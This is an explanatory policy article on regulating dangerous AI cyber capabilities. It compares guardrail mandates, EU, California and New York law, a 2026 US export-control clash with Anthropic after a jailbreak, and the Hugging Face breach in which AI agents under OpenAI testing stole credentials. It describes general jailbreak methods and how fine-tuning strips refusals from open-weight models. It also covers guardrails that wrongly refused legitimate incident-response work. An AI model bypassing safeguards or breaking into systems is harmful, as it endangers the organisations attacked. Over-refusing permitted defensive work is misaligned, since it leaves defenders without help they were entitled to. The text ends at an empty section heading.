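# Regulating Dangerous AI Capabilities: Mandatory Guardrails or Assessment of System-Level Effects

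## What can a regulator restrict when an AI capability is dangerous?

Regulation of dangerous AI capabilities aims to keep AI models from helping people cause serious harm, especially by attacking computer networks or making biological or chemical weapons. A government can impose a guardrail mandate, which legally requires a model's developer to add safeguards that block or limit certain requests. Or it can start with a system-level assessment, an estimate of how a model or a rule changes total harm, accounting for attackers, defenders, other available models and society's own defences. It then acts where the estimate shows the most to gain, which may have little to do with the model itself. Many proposals combine elements of both, but the two approaches lead to different laws and place the burden on different people.

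Dangerous capabilities are hard to restrict when they are dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The usual example in cybersecurity is the search for software flaws that would let an outsider read private data or run commands. A maintainer and an attacker do the same work to find a flaw, but the maintainer then writes a patch (corrected code) and sends it to users, while the attacker writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to get in). *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, notes that the wording of a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" does not show which of the two is asking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that because of this overlap, overly broad restrictions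 can slow the spread of defensive tools.

### From an ability to actual harm

A dangerous capability does no harm by itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain: somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them puts it to a harmful use, and that use causes an initial harm, such as a break-in, which leads to a wider impact, such as lost lives or money. Policy tools are easier to place if the chain is divided slightly differently, into capability, access, intent, attempt, defence and recovery. Suppose a model can find a flaw in the software that a hospital's staff use to log in from home.

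A developer can limit the capability itself by leaving certain material out of the training data, or by training the model further to suppress what it has learned (called unlearning). Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Filtering is therefore probably more promising for virology than for finding software flaws, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

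Most of the tools now in dispute restrict access. The bluntest is to withhold release. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was offering Mythos, a model with a marked ability to find and exploit flaws, only through a tightly controlled consortium called Project Glasswing. Guardrails are milder, since anyone may use the model but it refuses some requests. Access tiers lie in between, giving users who have proved their identity and purpose a version with fewer guardrails. Gold describes OpenAI opening such a programme to vetted government bodies in the United States, from federal agencies to local offices.

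Companies made those decisions, but a regulator could order the same measures or merely ask for them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026) quotes the minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling developers not to release what they cannot adequately control. It also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that the government's announcement placed no obligation on developers.

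Intent is mainly a matter for criminal law, though a provider's ability to trace and suspend accounts can also deter attackers. In some cases, there is no human intent to deter. *The new rules of cybersecurity* (Tyagi and Chandola, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

A person who wants to carry out an attack first needs tools and materials, and monitoring and screening both apply at this stage. A provider that monitors use may notice a run of suspicious requests and close the account before the attack begins. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences, and this check works whether or not the customer ever used an AI model.

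Once an exploit reaches the hospital, the outcome depends on whether the hospital has installed the patch and whether anyone notices the intruder. Governments can fund and staff these defences directly. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes have used advanced AI models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government IT. If an attack still succeeds, backups and a rehearsed incident response (the work of expelling the intruder and restoring service) can cut the disruption from a month to an afternoon.

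Bernardi and colleagues call measures that target development and diffusion "capability-modifying" and measures that target the later steps "adaptation". A society's capacity to adapt is part of its resilience, which is the ability of its institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. A regulator can also try to measure resilience.

Stopping half the attackers at one link does not necessarily halve the harm, because the links are not independent. An attacker whom one model refuses may turn to another, in which case the restriction has stopped fewer people than it seems to have. Restricting access may also keep a flaw-finding model from the hospital's security staff and the people who maintain its log-in software, who could use it to strengthen the defence link. A measure near the start of the chain can therefore weaken a link near the end. The size of either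 effect cannot be worked out from the chain alone.

### How a guardrail works

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one might catch what another misses. Some are trained into the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on demonstrations and human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to decline requests such as help with stealing passwords. These refusals are learned tendencies, and people can find wordings that the training did not cover. Bengio and colleagues list several methods: putting the request into Morse code, asking in a language that was rare in the training data, or breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over separate conversations. Developers collect these tricks, known as jailbreaks, and train the model against them, and attackers then look for new ones. Many leading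 models now resist most of the older methods, but one public initiative gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. One is a classifier, a separate program that scores text for signs of misuse. The provider can run one on the user's request before the model answers and another on the answer before the user receives it. When a score passes a set threshold, the provider's software withholds the answer, records the exchange or flags it for review. Choosing a stricter threshold stops more attackers but also more honest programmers. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting its classifiers.

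Providers that monitor accounts can examine a user's whole record. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider this a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. Hundreds of queries from one account may show a pattern that no single query does, and an analyst can compare them with an attack that has already taken place. That comparison, however, may come only after the damage is done. Bengio and colleagues note that providers also block accounts associated with known malicious actors before those accounts send a harmful request.

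### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the developer, or a company working with it, runs the model. But some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of some of their models, which are the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on their own machine.

The developer can't enforce its guardrails on a downloaded copy of the model. The copy's traffic doesn't pass through any classifiers on the developer's servers, and there is no user account to monitor or suspend. The copy keeps its trained refusals because they are part of the weights, but the new owner can remove them by training the model a little further on harmful examples. Bernardi and colleagues cite research showing that small teams can do this cheaply. The developer also can't take the release back.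 A hosting site can delete its download page, which deters casual users, but people who already have the files keep them and can pass them on.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, because later training has less to restore. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. They add that the robustness of such protections is still hard to evaluate, so it is uncertain how well they would work against real attackers. A regulator therefore has the most influence over the developer of an open-weight model before publication. After that, rules have to apply to the hosting sites, the users or the likely targets.

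### What a rule applies to, and how it works

A regulator can apply a rule to the model, the person using it, or the surrounding infrastructure, such as hospital networks, software suppliers and DNA manufacturers. A single proposal can cover all three. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, recommends that governments require developers, model hosts, organisations that build applications on the models, and users to secure whatever each of them controls. It also recommends that governments help modernise cyber defences.

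The other question is how the rule works. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) sets out the usual distinctions. Prescriptive regulation lays down specific behaviour, technology or processes and penalises departures from them; a licensing requirement is one form of it. Performance-based regulation names a result and leaves the firm to find its own way there. Management-based regulation requires the firm to evaluate the risks that its business creates and to draw up a plan for handling them. Each method can apply to each object, as some invented rules for cybersecurity show:

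| | Prescribed measure | Required result | Required procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer runs a filter for malware requests | Expert testers extract harmful help in no more than a stated share of attempts | The developer assesses cyber risks before release and writes a plan for them |
| User | The provider checks an identity document before granting wider access | Misuse by approved users stays below a stated rate | The provider assesses the risks its customers pose and documents how it vets them |
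| Infrastructure | The hospital installs urgent patches within a fixed number of days | The hospital restores critical services within a fixed number of hours | The hospital reviews its own weaknesses and rehearses its response |

India already has a prescriptive rule. According to Tyagi and Chandola, the national incident-response agency, Cert-In, requires reports of specified cybersecurity incidents within six hours.

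Separating the question of what to regulate from the question of how to regulate it makes some objections easier to answer. Someone who fears that a mandatory filter will be out of date in a year is objecting to the rule prescribing a specific measure, and might accept a rule that requires the same model to achieve a result instead. If the concern is that attackers will switch to a different model, rewriting the rule for the first model will not help, because the objection is to the choice of what to regulate.

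In "system-level assessment", "system" means society and its infrastructure, including hospitals, software maintainers and police, but other authors use the word for the software built around a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use "system governance" to mean governing the products that companies build on top of models. One of their examples is Big Sleep, which joins a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero day", a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. Such additions can make a model more capable than it was when its developer tested it, which is a good reason to look beyond the model. However, a rule for these products still governs AI and does not change other parts of society's infrastructure, such as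 a hospital's network.

### The disagreement over where to act

Those who favour guardrails on the model point out that only a few companies can train the most capable models, whereas organisations everywhere need to patch their software and many are slow to do so. A safeguard in the model works before any harm occurs and covers everyone at once. Even an imperfect one is worth having if it stops unskilled attackers and delays the others while defenders make repairs. Gold reports that Anthropic defends its restrictions on Mythos as a way to slow an arms race with hackers. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some interventions belong at the level of the model and that blanket statements against them are unhelpful. Goemans and colleagues want governance to reach beyond the model, but they acknowledge that many of the striking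 demonstrations of added tools used models at or near the frontier, so the model may remain the main point of leverage. The argument for making guardrails compulsory is that developers otherwise choose for themselves, and Bernardi and colleagues expect some to leave safeguards off, for instance because they can reduce the quality of the product. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society.

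Those who would start from system-level effects reply that the model usually lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, whose text is ordinary. The malicious part is the linked web page or attachment, which the model never sees, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions mainly deprive defenders, because attackers will avoid models whose providers watch them and use open-weight models with the refusals removed. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, and should have the best models, with monitoring for abuse.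 Tyagi and Chandola want cybersecurity rules to put more weight on operational resilience, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation. Bernardi and colleagues add that as training costs fall and the number of developers grows, a government that relied only on controlling capabilities would eventually have to supervise ever smaller firms and perhaps individual citizens. They would keep the controls on models and build up adaptation as well.

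## What would a guardrail mandate require, and which rules come close to one?

A legislature that wants mandatory guardrails must decide what to require of developers. It could specify what a model must refuse to do, or set a standard of performance. It could instead require a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and reduces severe risks, or require a regulator's approval before release. These rules would lead to very different court cases, and a developer could comply with one while breaking another.

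### Four forms of mandate

The clauses in this table are invented, and real ones would be longer.

| Form | Model clause | Violation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed refusals | The provider shall ensure that the model refuses every request for code that exploits a software flaw. | The model writes such code | A transcript that the regulator can reproduce |
| Performance standard | In the regulator's test, expert testers shall obtain prohibited help in no more than 1% of attempts. | The true rate is above 1% | Enough attempts to rule out bad luck |
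| Safety framework | The developer shall publish a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, and shall follow it. | The developer has no plan or departs from it | A comparison of the plan with internal records and staff testimony |
| Approval before release | No developer shall release a covered model without the regulator's written permission. | The developer releases the model anyway | The release date and the lack of a permit |

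A rule that prescribes refusals is easy to write but probably the hardest kind of mandate to make workable. A single transcript of a model answering a prohibited request proves a violation, and someone will eventually produce one for every model on the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some way. The regulator would therefore have to punish every developer or choose which ones to punish. It could instead require only that developers install a filter, but then a bad filter would satisfy the law.

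A performance standard allows some attempts to succeed, so compliance must be tested statistically. Suppose the cap is 1% and the testers make 300 independent attempts. If none succeeds, the provider can claim compliance with about 95% confidence, since a model with a true rate of 1% would produce no successes only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). To prove a violation with the same confidence, the regulator needs at least seven successes, because a model exactly at the cap would produce seven or more about 3% of the time. With one to six successes, neither side can prove its case at that confidence, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

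The cap also applies to a single attempt, but attackers can try again. Someone with 100 independent tries at a model that lets through 1% has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, because a wording that works once may keep working. The clause would therefore have to specify the testers' skill, their time and the number of tries. It would also need to limit wrongly refused requests, or a developer could pass by refusing nearly all security work.

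A safety framework avoids these measurement problems by letting the developer set its own standard. This approach, called management-based regulation, can be enforced before anyone has agreed on a test, but its obvious weakness is that a vague plan is hard to violate. Some expert opinion also favours procedures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The measures that stood out were incident reporting with the sharing of security information, and risk assessments and outside model audits before deployment. The survey recorded what experts expected to work, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

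Requiring approval before release is the simplest mandate to enforce, but it leaves the regulator to decide all the hard questions when it sets its criteria. The regulator could demand particular refusals, a low enough bypass rate or a satisfactory framework. If it doesn't publish its criteria, developers won't learn what the law requires until they apply for approval.

### What the existing laws require

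The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The article doesn't mention refusals, filters or bypass rates. Recital 114, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, gives risk-management policies as an example of mitigation.

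Article 55 requires less than a system-level assessment, although the Act defines systemic risk broadly. Article 3(65) describes it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their negative effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duty under Article 55 falls on the provider of one model. That provider can change its own product, but it can't patch a hospital's log-in software, and it has little information about what attackers do with rival models. The definition also counts only negative effects, so a provider could comply fully with Article 55 without estimating how many attacks its model helps defenders prevent.

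The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 55 requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission an adequate alternative. Signatories to its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) write a framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. The chapter lists input and output filters, trained refusals and staged access for vetted users as examples of mitigation, but doesn't require any particular one. Signatories should choose safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and should generally adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. This is the start of a performance standard, but it has no numerical threshold or common test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview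 of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't obviously cover a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant, which is the case most cyber guardrails address.

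The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have restricted release without requiring particular guardrails. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

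All of these laws therefore rely mainly on procedures. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed what a safety framework should contain and traced its entries to the Code or to SB 53, so a developer can probably write one document for both. The Code comes closest to a guardrail mandate because signatories must justify the strength of their safeguards as well as describe them.

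### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States government went further in June 2026, using export law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

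Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call on another subject with White House officials. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials.

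Officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source who said the White House suspected a China-linked group had used it. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request. Anthropic told Albergotti that officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. The evidence that the jailbreak triggered the controls is much firmer than the evidence of unauthorised access.

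Accounts of 12 June differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune (2026) also reports that senior officials described the controls as a last resort. The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

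The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including those inside the United States or on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

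Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so calling that a release is a considerable stretch. Mayer Brown points to three opinions the department published between 2009 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The industry had relied on those opinions. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

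The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, based on the dates in Digital Policy Alert. Fable's users regained access the next day.

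Anthropic's only technical change to the safeguards was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could learn the technique.

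On that scale, the Amazon finding would probably score low. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. However, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

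### Was it an unwritten guardrail mandate?

For the episode to count as a guardrail mandate, the government must have demanded stronger guardrails and penalised a refusal, and other developers must be able to tell what would satisfy the demand. The demand and the penalty are fairly clear. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic lost its two best models until it reached an agreement. The agreed terms were milder than the reported demand, since the new classifier stops one bypass technique most of the time.

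The lesson for other developers is much less clear. Nobody published a bypass rate or a list of forbidden outputs, and when Mythos 5 returned, Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having weaker guardrails, because the government could choose its users. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. This looks more like approval before release, triggered by a model's capability and based on unwritten criteria, than a rule about guardrails.

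Officials have since encouraged that reading. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary route for companies to share models with the government before release. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid that route.

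The different forms of mandate would have treated Amazon's finding differently. Under prescribed refusals, the one exploit would have been enough to establish a violation. A performance standard would have required many more attempts to establish one. Under a framework duty, the question would have been whether Anthropic had followed its own plan, and the company had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks. An approval regime would have moved the argument to before 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection.

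The administration acted mainly because it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and use the capabilities they restrict. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials also wanted time to harden national security systems. Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that this kind of letter needs no review by other departments.

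Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the restriction damaged the defences that the government wanted to build. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he writes that American companies and agencies have a limited time to repair software with advanced models before adversaries have similar ones. He cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind. In his view, every week without access uses up some of that time, and defenders should have the tools even if some malicious actors get them too. He adds that allies will hesitate to depend on models that Washington can withdraw without warning. Ferren does support some restrictions, including tighter control of the advanced chips that reach China, and he wants decisions about models to be transparent and consistent.

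It is hard to see how the 18 days helped against the jailbreak. If weaker models could do the same work, an attacker lost almost nothing when Fable became unavailable. The suspicion about Mythos is a better reason for urgency, but closing the suspect accounts would have addressed it, and a stronger filter on Fable wouldn't have. Ferren's argument is stronger on the public record, though the government may have held evidence that it didn't disclose.

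### The case for a written mandate

The June order was a problem largely because nobody had written the rule down, so it isn't evidence against mandates in general and may even support them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observes that if the government won't consider broader safety rules, it may have only one-off private directives to use.

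The economic argument for a mandate is that the harm falls on outsiders. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack has no contract with the developer and no say in how strict its filters are. The developer has to build the filters and deal with the customers they annoy, while most of the benefit goes to others. A developer in that position will tend to provide less protection than would be best for society.

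But outsiders such as the hospital's patients are also harmed when a filter blocks a defender. A mandate that penalises only harmful answers makes the developer attend to the harm from answering and ignore the harm from refusing. Moussouris similarly says that all models need to be able to help defenders in this way if defence is to keep pace. The harm to outsiders therefore justifies some intervention, but showing that stricter guardrails are the right one requires an estimate of both effects.

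Competition is another reason not to leave safeguards to developers. The best evidence is Anthropic's change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with an unusually strong public commitment to safety had made its most demanding promise depend on what its rivals were doing, as we would expect if competition weakens voluntary safeguards.

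The evidence is narrow because the pledge concerned pausing development, which is a much greater burden on a developer than using filters. Less than four months later, the same company launched Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards ever, after doubling the number of staff working on them. Competition seems so far to have eroded only the most demanding promise. A framework duty would not have prevented the change either. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the public would learn of a lower standard, but the developer could still adopt it. To prevent developers from lowering their standards this way, a legislature would have to write the minimum into the law itself.

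A developer that must follow a national minimum, however, still competes with foreign developers that need not, and may now lose customers to them. This objection is weaker in a market as large as the EU's, where the AI Act also covers foreign providers that offer their models there. It is strongest when a country acts alone on a capability that foreign models will soon match.

The remaining argument is that a common minimum standard is enforceable and fair. With so few companies at the frontier, a regulator can inspect all of them, and none gains by skimping on safeguards. Just after the June dispute, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. At the House hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly takes the form of private letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply to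 everyone.

A minimum standard for guardrails would need an agreed measure, though, and there isn't one yet. Anthropic says the industry has no consensus on how to rate a jailbreak's severity, which is why it proposed a scale. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, argues that the government should watch and learn before it adopts strict rules. He suggests tracking how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how serious they are, whether vendors patch them, and what older models can find. A threshold set too early might reward the developer best at passing the test, and a legislature could take years to correct it.

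This objection is strong against rules that prescribe refusals or set a fixed bypass rate, but much weaker against duties to test, report and explain, which would produce most of the data Uren wants. Governments can reasonably impose those duties now. A binding performance standard would have to wait until testers can agree on what counts as a bypass and how many honest requests a filter may block to prevent one.

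## Can guardrails tell attackers from defenders?

A guardrail can fail by letting an attacker through (a missed attack) or by refusing someone with a legitimate purpose (a false block). Developers and outside testers have mostly looked for missed attacks. False blocks got much less attention until July 2026, when a company under attack found it couldn't use the leading commercial models to investigate.

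### The lockout at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI was testing the agents, but Hugging Face didn't know that when it began its investigation. Its responders had to reconstruct the attack from the more than 17,000 recorded events the agents left behind, list the credentials they had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

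This would usually take days, so the responders gave the job to AI models. They first tried frontier models on the providers' servers, but the work involved submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit payloads, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines and did the analysis in hours. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

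The switch after the lockout delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an article by the networking company Cisco's threat researchers, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. Cisco Talos adds that Hugging Face could switch at short notice because its business is hosting open-weight models, and that most organisations lack the expertise. A hospital in the same position might have had to read the log by hand.

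Opponents of strict guardrails immediately cited the case. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, who wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". A month earlier, Sacks had defended the administration's demand that Anthropic fix Fable 5's safeguards. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. His business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restrictions on them.

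The company's written disclosure was more moderate. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," the company wrote, and it advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. Ng (2026), whose letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* defends open-weight models, also accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. Ng would put more effort into responsible use than into making the model itself safe.

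Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned, but it didn't name them, so outsiders can't check which filters failed or whether anyone has corrected them. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. Membership gives Hugging Face an exemption but leaves the filter unchanged for anyone who hasn't applied. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, doubts that exemptions are enough in an emergency. He wrote for SANS, a security training institute, that a fallback has to be a tested model rather than an exception process.

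### Why filters block the wrong people

Like the search for software flaws, incident response produces requests that read the same whether a defender or an attacker sends them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, give the example of someone who asks how a persistence mechanism lets malware survive a restart. Hugging Face's requests were even harder to classify because they contained an attacker's actual commands.

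A filter that works on the text has no information about whose server the commands ran on or whether the owner had agreed to a test. Anthropic makes this point about penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic says this work is distinguished from a crime by who does it and under what authorisation. A user can claim authorisation in the request, but an attacker can make the same claim.

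Providers also cause some false blocks on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it considers probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin catches harmful requests that a more exact setting would miss. It also means that a jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier will often unlock something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users.

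Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four classes. The classifiers should block everything in the "prohibited" class, such as writing ransomware. They should also block "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and exploit development, until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. They allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but still block a large fraction. The "benign" class includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any requests in this class and describes any blocks as likely false positives.

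By that standard, a filter's blocking of Hugging Face's log analysis was an error, but blocking a hired penetration tester is intended behavior, even though the tester is also a defender. A developer could therefore report very few errors by its own definition while refusing much of the routine work of security professionals.

### The effect of base rates

Even an accurate filter can block more requests from defenders than from attackers if defenders send far more requests. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests, 1% of them from attackers, and its filter blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 5% of legitimate ones. The filter would block 950 of the 1,000 attacker requests and 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate ones, so only about 16% of the blocked requests would come from attackers.

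The table shows the results when the provider changes the threshold or attackers are rarer. The error rates for the stricter and looser filters are also assumptions.

| Setting | Attacker requests blocked | Attacker requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate blocks per attacker block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter (95% and 5%), 1% attackers | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 5.2 |
| Stricter filter (99% and 15%), 1% attackers | 990 | 10 | 14,850 | 15 |
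| Looser filter (80% and 1%), 1% attackers | 800 | 200 | 990 | 1.2 |
| Original filter, 0.1% attackers | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 53 |

The last column equals the number of legitimate requests per attacker request, multiplied by the false-block rate and divided by the share of attacks the filter catches. With 99 legitimate requests for each attacker request, the original filter's false-block rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for it to stop as many attackers as defenders. If attackers are ten times rarer, an equally accurate filter stops about ten times as many defenders for each attacker it stops.

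The filter may still be a good idea despite these counts, because a successful attack may do far more damage than a refused question. The original filter is worth having if blocking an attacker's request prevents more than 5.2 times the harm that blocking a legitimate one causes. That condition seems fairly easy to meet when the request is for help with a serious attack, unless the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

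The stricter filter has to meet a much harder condition. Compared with the original, it stops 40 more attacker requests and 9,900 more legitimate ones, or about 250 legitimate requests for each additional attacker request. The average of 15 in the table doesn't show this. A regulator deciding how strict a filter should be ought to look at how many legitimate requests are blocked to stop the last few attacks, since the filter as a whole may be worthwhile when the final tightening isn't.

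The right ratio also varies with the request. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) observe that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, while the benefits to defenders are spread over many ordinary uses. This favours a strict filter for the few requests that could contribute to a disaster and a loose one for routine work, rather than a single threshold for everything related to cybersecurity.

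### How often models refuse legitimate work

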